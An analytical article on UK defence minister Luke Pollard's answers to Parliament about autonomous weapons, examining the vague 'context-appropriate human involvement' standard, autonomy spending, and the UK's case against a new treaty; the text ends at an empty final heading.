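# Luke Pollard's parliamentary answers on autonomous weapons and human control

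## Pollard's role and the policy he inherited

Luke Pollard is a British Labour and Co-operative politician who has been a minister at the Ministry of Defence since July 2024. His job includes answering questions from other members of Parliament (MPs) about the ministry's work. A few of his answers concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. No Act of Parliament deals specifically with these weapons. British policy on them consists of ministry papers and ministers' statements to Parliament, so his few short answers matter more than they otherwise would.

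Pollard has represented Plymouth Sutton and Devonport, a constituency with a large naval base, since 2017. In opposition he became shadow armed forces minister on 3 February 2022 and kept the brief until the general election of July 2024. He made no known statement in those years on human control of autonomous weapons, so his answers in office cannot be compared with an earlier view. Keir Starmer made him Minister for the Armed Forces on 9 July 2024 and moved him on 6 September 2025 to a more senior post, Minister of State for Defence Readiness and Industry. When Andy Burnham formed a government in July 2026, Wes Streeting became Defence Secretary and Pollard stayed. The official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), includes him among the ministers who "will remain", and his government biography, *Luke Pollard MP*, dates the reappointment to 21 July. He still had the same title on 10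 November 2026, when he gave a speech about the maritime industry (*Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP's speech at ISPC*, 2026).

Pollard's change of job in 2025 shaped what MPs ask him. Until then, Maria Eagle held the procurement brief and Pollard answered for the armed forces. According to the biography, he now leads on "AI capability and industry", defence exports and the Global Combat Air Programme, a fighter aircraft project with Italy and Japan. He therefore answers both for buying autonomous systems and for the limits on their use, and MPs have asked him far more about buying them.

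### How parliamentary answers work

To get a government position on the record, an MP can table a written question to a department, and a minister replies in print. An "ordinary" question is dated two days after the MP tables it. By convention the MP can expect a reply within seven days, though UK Parliament's *Written answers* says no rule enforces this. For a "named day" question, the MP picks the date and must give at least two days' notice. An MP may table up to five named day questions a day.

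Ministers do not strictly follow the seven-day convention. On 10 March 2026 an MP asked whether the law could force AI companies with military contracts to run "fully autonomous lethal operations". Pollard replied on 23 April, more than six weeks later, with the Easter recess in between. The text is in *Armed Forces* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the official record.

MPs also give notice of oral questions, which they put to ministers in the Commons chamber. The official list from UK Parliament (2025) shows that the Labour MP for Penrith and Solway tabled a question on 24 June 2025 about whether regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate. Pollard answered it on 30 June. The MP may then ask a follow-up without notice, for which the minister has a briefing folder but no answer written for the exact question. Pollard's replies in that exchange, which Westminster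 Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* gives in full, are therefore the least scripted remarks he is known to have made to the Commons on the subject.

The Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021) explains that policy officials draft much of the text of written answers, and that analysts, lawyers and the people who run services may add to it. But "Ministers are responsible for the answers they give to Parliamentary questions," as the Cabinet Office minister Ben Gummer wrote in a 2016 reply (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2016). Pollard told an MP in April 2026 that ministry officials may use large language models to help draft policy and legislation, with officials responsible for the result (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). He did not mention parliamentary answers.

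According to the House of Commons Information Office's *Parliamentary Questions*, questions oblige ministers to explain and defend what their departments do. Under the convention of collective responsibility, a minister who cannot support government policy in public should resign. Pollard's answers are therefore good evidence of what the Ministry of Defence will defend, but rather weak evidence of what he privately believes.

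Two of Pollard's replies about spending show how impersonal the wording can be. On 3 December 2025, he told an MP how much the ministry had spent, in an answer that began "Uncrewed and Autonomous systems are integral to the modern way of warfighting" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). On 26 January 2026, he answered a question about spending in the next Parliament with the same opening sentence and the same figure for past spending (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The department had a paragraph ready, and the phrases about human control that recur in his other answers probably have a similar history, so it makes little sense to read a change of mind into every small change of wording.

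Pollard answers questions from MPs. Members of the House of Lords address theirs to the government as a whole, as UK Parliament explains, and a minister who sits in the Lords replies. For defence, that minister is Lord Coaker, who also leads on arms control in the ministry. When Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, asked in October 2024 whether the government supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, Coaker answered, as UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons* reported. An MP's question can also go to another department. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, and Uma Kumaran, a Foreign Office minister, gave the reply in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026). Pollard says little about diplomacy in his answers partly because other ministers handle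 it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness before a Lords committee defined an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". The witness included warship air defences, the active protection weapons on tanks and even mines. When a warship's air-defence gun is switched to automatic, for example, its radar picks up an incoming missile, its computer checks the missile's speed and course against settings that people chose earlier, and the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. Such guns do not need modern AI, and navies have had them for decades.

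The British government has no agreed operative definition of its own for autonomous weapons. It uses a narrower term, "fully autonomous weapon", for a weapon that works without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Such involvement is the UK's test for an acceptable weapon, and it means human control whose form and timing depend on the situation.

The terms "autonomous" and "fully autonomous" are easy to confuse. In January 2022 Jeremy Quin, then the Conservative minister for defence procurement, wrote that the UK had "no intention of developing fully autonomous systems" that operate without human intervention in the chain of command and control. In the next paragraph of the same answer, which is in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he promised human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". A minister can rule out fully autonomous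 weapons without giving up autonomous ones because the government distinguishes between them. The ship's gun is autonomous, but the government would not call it fully autonomous because people set its limits and remain responsible for it.

### The policy before Labour took office

On 15 June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on military uses of AI. In it, the ministry committed to five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. It did not "rule out incorporating AI within weapon systems", but it required context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also warned that real-time human supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance".

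That last line worried the Bishop of Oxford, a member of the Lords. He asked when supervision would be a constraint, and whether the government could assure him that a human would supervise British weapons at the point of any decision to take a life (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons*, 2022). Baroness Goldie, the defence minister in the Lords, replied on 4 August 2022 that the ministry opposed AI weapons that lacked "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". She added that this involvement could be live supervision or control through a system's settings (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). If settings are enough, nobody has to be watching when the weapon fires, which is the moment the bishop had asked about.

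Within weeks, Goldie was also asked what plans the government had to elaborate on the phrase, so that officials and officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). Quin had used the phrase in January, before the policy paper was published, and Pollard's 2026 answers still depend on it.

A Lords special committee on AI in weapon systems then examined the policy as a whole. It took evidence during 2023, including from James Cartlidge, by then the procurement minister, in a session published by UK Parliament. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared in December 2023. UK Parliament published the committee's own summary under the title *Aspiration vs reality*, which suggests that members thought the ministry had fallen short of its slogan.

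The committee wanted states to agree swiftly on an international instrument that would set criteria for deciding whether an autonomous weapon system can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict), and prohibit only the systems that fail them. It placed "the retention of human moral agency" at the centre of those criteria. The instrument could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law, according to the list of recommendations on Battle Updates. The committee also wanted a larger role for Parliament in decisions about these weapons, an effort to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control, and an operational definition of an autonomous weapon system.

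The Conservative government replied in February 2024, declining to adopt an operative definition and maintaining that existing IHL was an adequate framework. Without a definition, an MP cannot easily establish which British systems a minister's later assurances cover. Labour won the election less than five months after that reply and kept most of the previous government's vocabulary. In October 2025, when an MP asked Pollard what ethical frameworks governed military AI, he cited JSP 936, the ministry's internal policy on dependable AI (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025).

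### The money behind autonomy

Labour changed spending on autonomy much more than the wording of the policy. In a November 2025 answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Pollard said the Strategic Defence Review, published on 2 June 2025, had recommended "a shift towards greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" in the conventional forces. In a reply on 3 December, he said the review had added £2 billion for autonomy during the current Parliament, bringing the total to about £4 billion. The ministry had so far spent over £450 million on uncrewed systems, including more than £300 million on research and development over the previous year.

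He promised further detail in a Defence Investment Plan "to be published this year". The plan came out in June 2026. On 17 July Pollard summarised it for an MP in a reply whose official text is UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026):

- over £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years, including uncrewed ground vehicles, autonomous fighter jets and a "Hybrid Navy" that combines crewed and uncrewed vessels
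- £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, the people who decide and the weapons that strike
- £1.6 billion over four years, ringfenced, for UK Defence Innovation, a body that funds new technology

He also mentioned targeted investments in AI, without a total, for projects meant to speed up decisions and improve targeting.

The £4 billion and £5 billion totals cover different periods (one Parliament, and the four years from 2026), so the difference between them does not show how much spending rose. Neither figure is a budget for autonomous weapons as defined above, because "uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board. A drone is uncrewed even if a remote pilot picks each target, and a robot vessel that searches for mines may be highly autonomous but unarmed. Pollard does not give a separate figure in his answers for machines that can select and attack a target.

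Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote on 14 October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that Burnham's government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI in the preceding weeks.

### What the record contains

At least fourteen of Pollard's answers since June 2025 concern autonomy or AI in defence. All but one, the oral exchange, date from his second post. Five of the written answers have "Autonomous Weapons" in their heading, but none of them deals with human control over the use of force. Three cover how much of the £4 billion the ministry had spent, had yet to allocate, and would spend in the next Parliament. In a fourth, Parallel Parliament's *Navy* (2025), Pollard described work on more flexible maritime regulation for experiments with autonomy. The fifth, Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is about a European scheme to build cheap weapons, starting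 with one to shoot down drones and missiles.

The two written answers that matter most for human control are under other headings. Pollard's reply of 23 April 2026 was to the question about AI companies, and his reply of 4 February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), concerns the use of AI in choosing targets. These replies and the oral exchange of June 2025 are the core of what he has told MPs about when a machine may take part in the use of force.

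Pollard also answered questions about particular systems. On 2 March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however the ministry uses AI. On 20 April, in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026), he described a "human-in-the-loop" rule for drones that search for explosives, under which trained personnel keep control of decisions to identify and neutralise them. The Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked about machine vision for one-way strike drones. This software lets a drone lock on to a target and follow it through the last phase of its flight. Pollard answered that the ministry was exploring the technology and that "policy development is ongoing" with its lawyers, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK exploring machine vision for strike drones*.

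## What "context-appropriate human involvement" rules out

On 23 April 2026 Pollard told an MP that the Ministry of Defence "explicitly rules out the development or use of autonomous capabilities" that lack "context appropriate human involvement". How much this prohibits depends on which kinds of involvement are appropriate, and Pollard did not explain that.

In question 119429, the MP asked whether firms that supply AI to the forces "could be legally required" to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations and mass surveillance, according to UK Parliament. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had just refused to let the Pentagon use its products for the same two purposes. On 24 February the Pentagon reportedly gave the company three days to drop both restrictions from a $200 million contract. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or compel it under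 the Defense Production Act if it refused, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

The MP's question, tabled on 10 March, named no company, so the link to Anthropic is an inference. It is fairly safe because the two uses match and "legally required" fits the threat of compulsion. On 23 March, a member of the Lords asked more directly what assurances the government had from Palantir, an American supplier of data software, about Washington's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Lord Coaker (2026) replied in *Palantir* that the ministry was satisfied with the assurances it had.

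Pollard answered only part of the question. He wrote that the ministry "does not compel companies outside of contracts", but the MP had asked about companies that already have contracts. He did not say whether a contract could oblige a supplier to support such operations. The MP had also asked what the law allows, but Pollard described only what the ministry does, so he did not say whether the government has any legal power to force a supplier. Anthropic and the Pentagon already had a contract and were quarrelling over its terms, so a promise to stay within "agreed contractual arrangements" would not have protected the company from pressure to agree to new ones.

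Pollard promised that the ministry's surveillance would be "lawful and proportionate" but did not say whether mass surveillance could ever be lawful or proportionate. His answer on weapons came closest to a refusal, since a ministry that rules out a type of weapon has no reason to make a supplier operate it. But he replaced the MP's phrase, "fully autonomous lethal operations", with the ministry's own test.

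### What counts as involvement

Pollard has not defined the test in any known answer. The fullest explanations come from the previous Conservative government, and he has not disowned them.

Baroness Goldie told the Bishop of Oxford in 2022 that people could in some cases keep rigorous control through safeguards and preset technical limits, without always watching in real time. Her example, in the text on Parallel Parliament, was a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences might have to detect the threat and open fire "faster than a human could react". She also said that human responsibility must be clear in all cases.

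When later asked to elaborate on the phrase, she replied on 20 September that officials and officers were still working on it. On whether particular weapons are acceptable, she pointed to legal reviews, according to Parallel Parliament. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Serving military lawyers carry out these reviews for the UK, and their findings inform the instructions for using each weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence did not give a yes or no answer when asked whether users must understand a weapon's effects in each specific context. It replied that it trains commanders and operators in the "appropriate parameters of use".

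The UK Ministry of Defence gave the promised elaboration in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024). It explained that context includes a system's purpose, its surroundings, the threats it may face and the risks in its own behaviour, and that these factors determine the type and timing of human involvement. A sea battle or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". Human involvement takes place wherever qualified and authorised people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" what a system does. The ministry's examples include testing and operator training before an attack, setting parameters and monitoring during it, and reports and investigations afterwards.

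The term "human involvement" is very broad here. It includes investigations after an attack, which may improve the next attack but cannot stop the one under investigation. Because people test every weapon and train its operators, hardly any weapon could fail the requirement for lack of human involvement alone. Whether a weapon is ruled out therefore depends almost entirely on whether the involvement is "appropriate", and the ministry itself judges that.

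### Three weapons under the test

Pollard's wording permits a drone that finds possible targets but cannot strike until its operator approves each one. Because a person decides on every attack, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, and almost anyone would accept that it has enough human involvement. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, calls this a "green-light" arrangement. In a "red-light" arrangement, the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.

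An operator can still approve a machine's output without properly checking it. In evidence to the Lords committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. He added that overloaded operators may feel they have no choice but to accept it. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, gave the committee an example from her own work. The week before, ChatGPT had reviewed her code badly, and she had introduced a bug by accepting its change, even though she knew about automation bias (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Pollard told an MP in February 2026 that AI could make targeting decisions faster (Parallel Parliament). Faster suggestions give an operator less time to check each one.

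The second case is Goldie's ship. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the UK already operates the Phalanx, an automatic air-defence gun. An MP could not tell from Pollard's sentence alone whether such a gun is acceptable on its automatic setting. Together with Goldie's answer, it is clear that the gun is acceptable, provided that people have set its limits and remain responsible. Few critics object. Nolan told the committee that the campaign was not asking anyone to give up missile defences. Enemark thought looser control was easier to justify when the targets are objects rather than people, and at sea or in the air, where there are usually few civilians to hit by mistake. He noted, however, that a shot at a missile could hit a civilian aircraft farther away.

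The third case is much harder. Someone sends a drone into a set area to hunt for a class of target, such as radars or tanks, and it attacks whatever fits. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that waits for a target, has worked this way for years. It searches a large area for an enemy radar signal and crashes into the source. It has a time limit and a geographical boundary, and it needs no link to an operator. Pollard's words don't settle whether such a weapon is allowed. Goldie's words could be read to permit it, since people choose the class, the area and the time limit in advance, but the ministry's remark about cities could be read to forbid it, at least in some places.

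Enemark used the Harpy to show that a weapon can have built-in restraints and still not be under meaningful human control. If people unexpectedly come near the radar, the weapon's settings no longer fit the situation they were chosen for, but the weapon apparently cannot call off the attack, and its operator may not be able to either.

Armies have now used weapons of this kind against people. In about 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that the people who launch such drones know "everything will be dead" inside the area they have chosen. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts that on 6 July 2026 Russia sent drones trained to seek fuel canisters towards a petrol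 station in Zaporizhzhia. One miscalculated its flight path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter.

Cole and Wilkinson call the Russian drone "fully autonomous" and say its attack was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. That description is less certain under the British test. People trained the drone, picked the kind of target and sent it towards the petrol station, and the ministry counts such decisions as involvement. A British official would presumably call their involvement inappropriate because civilians were so close, but would have to base that judgement on the context, since nothing in the published test forbids the method.

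### Denying a weapon that the ministry defines

James Cartlidge, the Conservative procurement minister, told the Commons that the UK had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them, as Forces News reported. The UK repeated this denial in a 2024 submission to the UN and gave its own narrow definition of such weapons.

Together, the denial and the definition mean the UK has told other states that it owns no weapon with an inappropriate level of human involvement. Since the ministry judges what is appropriate, this is close to saying that the ministry approves of its own weapons. Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns on military drones, made a similar complaint in *Killing By Code*, calling the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

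"Meaningless" goes a little too far. The 2024 response gives "involvement" some meaning, and a legal review could in principle find that a British weapon fails, which would make the denial false. But nobody outside the ministry can check it. Even an MP who knew exactly how a weapon worked would not know whether the ministry counted it as fully autonomous.

The Lords committee had offered a definition that an outsider could apply. Under it, a weapon is fully autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can find targets, choose among them and attack them lethally with no more input from its operator. A naval gun in automatic mode that can fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles would arguably qualify. The UK could then not easily deny having fully autonomous weapons, although it could still argue that they are justified.

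Before 2022 the ministry had used another definition, under which an autonomous system could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that, so the denial ruled none out. Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the change, but thought that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons and shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews, published their statement, *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*.

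Enemark objected to the term "fully autonomous". AI can take over one function of a weapon after another without making it fully autonomous, and human control may become unacceptably weak well before AI takes over the last function. A minister who denies having fully autonomous weapons has not shown that less autonomous ones are under adequate human control.

### The rival phrase and the case for flexibility

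Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explained this preference to the Lords committee in June 2023, saying that "context-appropriate" doesn't specify which contexts count, who decides what is appropriate, or how it is measured and verified. In the same session, Enemark was more positive about the British concept, which he thought might gain some traction internationally, but he said the work of figuring out what it means "has yet to be done".

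The rival phrase has no agreed definition either, as Enemark acknowledged. He suggested five signs that control is meaningful:

- People control the selection of targets and the decision to fire.
- They can intervene in time.
- They do not trust the AI too much.
- Others can fairly blame them if something goes wrong.
- The weapon's design includes this control, so that it does not depend only on how someone chooses to use it.

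These are still matters of degree, but an MP can ask how a particular weapon does on each. The Harpy plainly does badly on the first two.

The government has not rejected the rival phrase "meaningful human control". In 2024 it promised "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which makes control the aim and involvement the means. Goldie had also put "meaningful" in front of "context-appropriate". Pollard's sentence of April 2026 omits "meaningful", but this is weak evidence of any change in policy because ministry officials reuse and trim their wording.

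Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 thought the two phrases should be "similar in content". In evidence from April 2023, she listed questions that the government could answer to show what it would and would not accept. Would it accept a weapon that picks out people by their biometrics? Could the characteristics that mark something as a target change after activation without a person approving the change? Must users know what the weapon might mistake for a target? Should they set the number of strikes it can make in one attack? Article 36 first published the questions in 2019 and had already sought answers from the government. Pollard's known answers do not address them.

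The ministry's best argument for flexibility is that no single rule would suit every weapon. If a person had to approve each shot, a ship might sink before its crew could respond, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be dangerously loose for a drone over a town. Enemark agreed that the right degree of control varies with the target and the surroundings. The ministry also argued that a definition based on what a weapon can do would include systems that people had prevented from acting autonomously. It feared that a definition would become the starting point for a ban, while adversaries kept developing weapons without such scruples.

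These are good reasons for a test that varies with context, but much weaker reasons for not publishing how it varies. The ministry could allow automatic fire at missiles and still forbid any weapon that selects people as targets without approval. It could require time and area limits for each attack and let commanders set the figures. A definition based on how people use a weapon could address the ministry's worry about capability. Its fear of a ban is a diplomatic objection to definitions, but MPs would still need to know what British forces may do.

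### Firmer wording on nuclear weapons

The ministry has committed to human control without a contextual exception when it wanted to. Asked about safeguards for AI in the submarine-based deterrent, Pollard replied on 2 March 2026 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any potential application" of AI, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. Langford quoted the same wording in UK Defence Journal. Cartlidge, by then in opposition, had earlier asked whether AI supported routine nuclear operations or informed nuclear policy.

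This contrasts with the sentence of 23 April. Pollard specified what kind of control applies to nuclear weapons ("political", so presumably by elected ministers) and when it applies, but he specified neither for conventional weapons. An official could not satisfy the nuclear promise by setting a weapon's parameters and letting it choose when to fire.

Still, the promise covers less than it may appear to. Ministers could keep political control of nuclear weapons and still use AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise them on a response, and Pollard declined to discuss details on security grounds. The comparison with conventional weapons is also a little unfair to the ministry, because governments expect to make very few nuclear decisions, while a warship may have to shoot down several missiles in a minute. That difference explains why the ministry would not promise political control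 over every conventional shot, but not why there is no firm rule for weapons that search for and attack people.

### Taking the human out of the loop

In late May 2026 Al Carns, who then held Pollard's old job as armed forces minister, spoke to a newspaper after a drone industry summit in Riga. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, he said there must always be a human in the loop, but also an "ability to take the human out of the loop when required", since Britain's adversaries would not worry about keeping one there. He insisted that this was consistent with government policy, adding, "We have strict rules and regulations". His remarks have less formal standing than an answer to Parliament.

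Whether Carns contradicted Pollard depends on what he meant by the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that the term can refer to anything from high-level decisions to moment-by-moment control. If Carns meant approval of each strike, he said nothing new, because Goldie had accepted in 2022 that a ship might fire without it. If he meant all human involvement, he contradicted Pollard, who five weeks earlier had ruled out removing it. The first meaning seems more likely, because Carns claimed to be within the policy and said that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". The newspaper reported that some officials wanted to go further and make human involvement optional, which would be hard to reconcile with Pollard's sentence on any reading.

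Enemark had warned about the sort of ability Carns wanted. He argued that if an operator can hand the choice of target to the AI by flicking a switch, human control is less meaningful from the start, because the operator can so easily give it up under pressure.

Carns also gave the conduct of adversaries as a reason for removing people from the loop. That reason could apply almost anywhere, whereas Goldie's ship fires by itself because its crew cannot react in time, which is true only of very fast attacks. The ministry's 2024 list of contextual factors includes the "nature of possible threats", so an official could argue that an enemy's use of autonomous weapons makes looser human control appropriate for British ones. Pollard has given no known answer on whether he would accept that argument. He remained in his post, but Carns had left his by 22 June, when Hansard (2026) listed Louise Sandher-Jones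 in it.

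## Existing law or a new treaty

In the Commons on 30 June 2025, the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked Pollard what assessment he had made of "the adequacy of regulations on the use of autonomous weapons systems". Pollard first said that under the Strategic Defence Review, the forces would use autonomous and uncrewed machines alongside crewed ones. He then said, "We will always comply with the relevant regulatory framework and international humanitarian law" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). He called such compliance "absolutely essential" as Britain looked to use more AI-enabled weapons.

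In his follow-up, Campbell-Savours quoted the review's warning that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" with these technologies. He asked what specific measures the government was taking to prevent and mitigate harm from them, in the UK and abroad. Pollard agreed with him and replied that the UK maintained responsible AI even if adversaries used AI "in malign ways". He said the UK would obey the law and respect "the values of the society that we serve", and was "actively engaging in international dialogue" on responsible AI and lethal autonomy, at the UN and elsewhere. He ended by repeating that everything the UK did would comply with IHL.

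Pollard did not assess the rules in either reply; he promised only that Britain would follow them. The follow-up was partly about harm that other countries might do, which British compliance cannot prevent. The only measure he mentioned that might influence those countries was dialogue, and he did not say what Britain wanted from it. He did not mention a treaty, and none of his known answers deals with one.

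The government had already published its view that existing law is adequate. Campbell-Savours had given notice of his first question, so officials had time to put that view in Pollard's script. It is not known why they left it out.

### The argument in four premises

The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, sent to the UN in 2024, gives the fullest version of the government's argument. The text is undated, but it probably came from the Conservatives, who lost office that July. Labour has kept using it. In November 2025 the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty repeated one of its sentences almost word for word in a reply on Parallel Parliament.

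The argument has four premises:

1. IHL binds every weapon, including autonomous ones.
2. Autonomy opens no gap in that law.
3. States enforce the law on new weapons through their own legal reviews.
4. The right place to agree anything further is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

The first three are reasons to think a new treaty is unnecessary. The fourth is a reason to make one only if all the main military powers take part. A government can accept the fourth and still want a treaty, as France and Germany apparently do.

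Hardly anyone disputes that the duties in international humanitarian law (IHL) still apply when a machine picks the target. IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what they are about to hit.

### Whether autonomy opens a gap

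The United Kingdom told the UN that there was "no gap in the application of IHL" to autonomy in weapons. It called the law "technologically-agnostic, robust and flexible", and argued that autonomous systems might improve compliance by giving commanders better and faster analysis.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty, disagrees. The duty of precaution requires attackers to judge beforehand what an attack will do, but a weapon that uses machine learning may behave in ways its designers did not foresee. The law also treats each attack as the result of one decision, whereas in a swarm the choice of target can emerge from many machines interacting. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can check what its sensors detected, even after the strike.

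The Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a hard case for both sides. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with an Nvidia chip that anyone can buy. It killed three civilians, Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48), according to Moffett.

Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target, as the drone's programmers did, "likely amounts to a war crime". If so, the British government can fairly reply that the law already forbade the attack and Russia broke it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that a strike on an unverified target could violate existing law. But his main complaint is that the operators chose a type of target rather than a particular victim, so a court might find that nobody intended the deaths. He wants a treaty that imposes enforceable duties on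 states that use unpredictable weapons and makes the companies that build them liable.

"Gap" is a misleading word for much of this dispute, because existing rules cover the drone. But those rules do not specify how predictable a weapon must be, or how long it can search before the checks made at launch are out of date. Two governments could apply the same rule in good faith and reach opposite answers. At a CCW meeting in September 2026, Austria asked for legal clarity in place of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

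The government replies that states can clarify the law without adding to it. In 2024 it proposed an "authoritative statement" of how IHL applies to these weapons, together with best practice, and backed a set of draft articles. Such a text could settle many of the disputed points if states agreed on it and followed it. But a non-binding statement would do little about competitors who ignore common standards, the subject of Campbell-Savours's second question.

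Russia makes much the same case as Britain. At the September meeting its delegate said that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that the form of human control "should be left up to states to decide", according to the United Nations. Unlike Russia, Britain wants common standards and holds that no state should develop fully autonomous weapons. But both countries say that existing law is enough, and Russia sent the Zaporizhzhia drone, so that belief evidently does not guarantee restraint.

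### Reviews that other states cannot check

The third premise rests mainly on the legal reviews that Goldie cited in 2022. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances", so reviewers can approve a weapon for use at sea but not in a town. The United Kingdom also cited Article 82, which requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, so lawyers can advise during operations as well as before a weapon enters service.

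However, each state reviews its own weapons. The protocol does not create a body to inspect the reviews or oblige governments to publish them, and they rarely do. Russia is a party, but outsiders cannot find out whether its lawyers ever examined the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone. The United States is not a party, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. British reviews, however strict, do not constrain either country.

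Software makes weapons harder to review, because an update or a new battlefield can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed review. The UK's submission reasonably calls for checks throughout a system's life, including after any change to the system, its use or where it will operate.

The submission has no answer on secrecy, because it does not discuss publishing reviews. One obvious reason for keeping them secret is that a full review might show an enemy how to fool the weapon. That is a much weaker reason for withholding a description of the review method, or a list of the autonomous weapons that have passed and the conditions attached. With such a list, an MP could at least ask whether the ministry had approved a weapon for use in cities.

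### A forum that one state can block

Lord Coaker and Doughty have both been asked whether Britain supports a treaty, but Pollard has not. When Lord Browne asked Coaker in October 2024, he cited a UN speech from September in which Starmer had warned that states were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules". Coaker replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that Britain was committed to fulfilling the mandate of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Such an instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so Coaker neither confirmed nor ruled out British support for a treaty.

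In November 2025, Doughty was asked whether his department supported treaty negotiations in 2027. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the CCW was "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and that its conclusions would therefore have "the most meaningful impact". He cited the same mandate as Coaker but did not say whether the department supported negotiations in 2027.

The case for consensus is serious. The UK argued in 2024 that all countries developing these weapons, or likely to, should negotiate the rules and be bound by them. If Britain joined a treaty that Russia refused to sign, the treaty would limit British forces but not Russian ones.

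But consensus lets one state block an agreement. In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, Minor (2024) blamed the deadlock in the CCW largely on Russia, which she thought was "effectively vetoing progress". She urged Labour to negotiate through the UN General Assembly with whichever states were willing, in the hope that their rules would influence the rest. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, Russia was one of a small group of states, including the UK, the United States and India, that used the consensus rule in December 2021 to block progress towards regulation.

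Britain already belongs to treaties of the kind Minor wants. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) called the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture" and promised to keep urging states to join. Supporters negotiated both bans outside the CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either one. The government can therefore hardly argue that a treaty is worthless without those two countries.

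The same paper contains a point in the government's favour. It noted that more states would soon be bound only by the CCW's own, looser rules on mines. Several European countries that feared Russia were then leaving the mine ban. Countries under serious threat may leave a treaty that a likely enemy has not signed, and they might abandon limits on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

### From refusal to no answer

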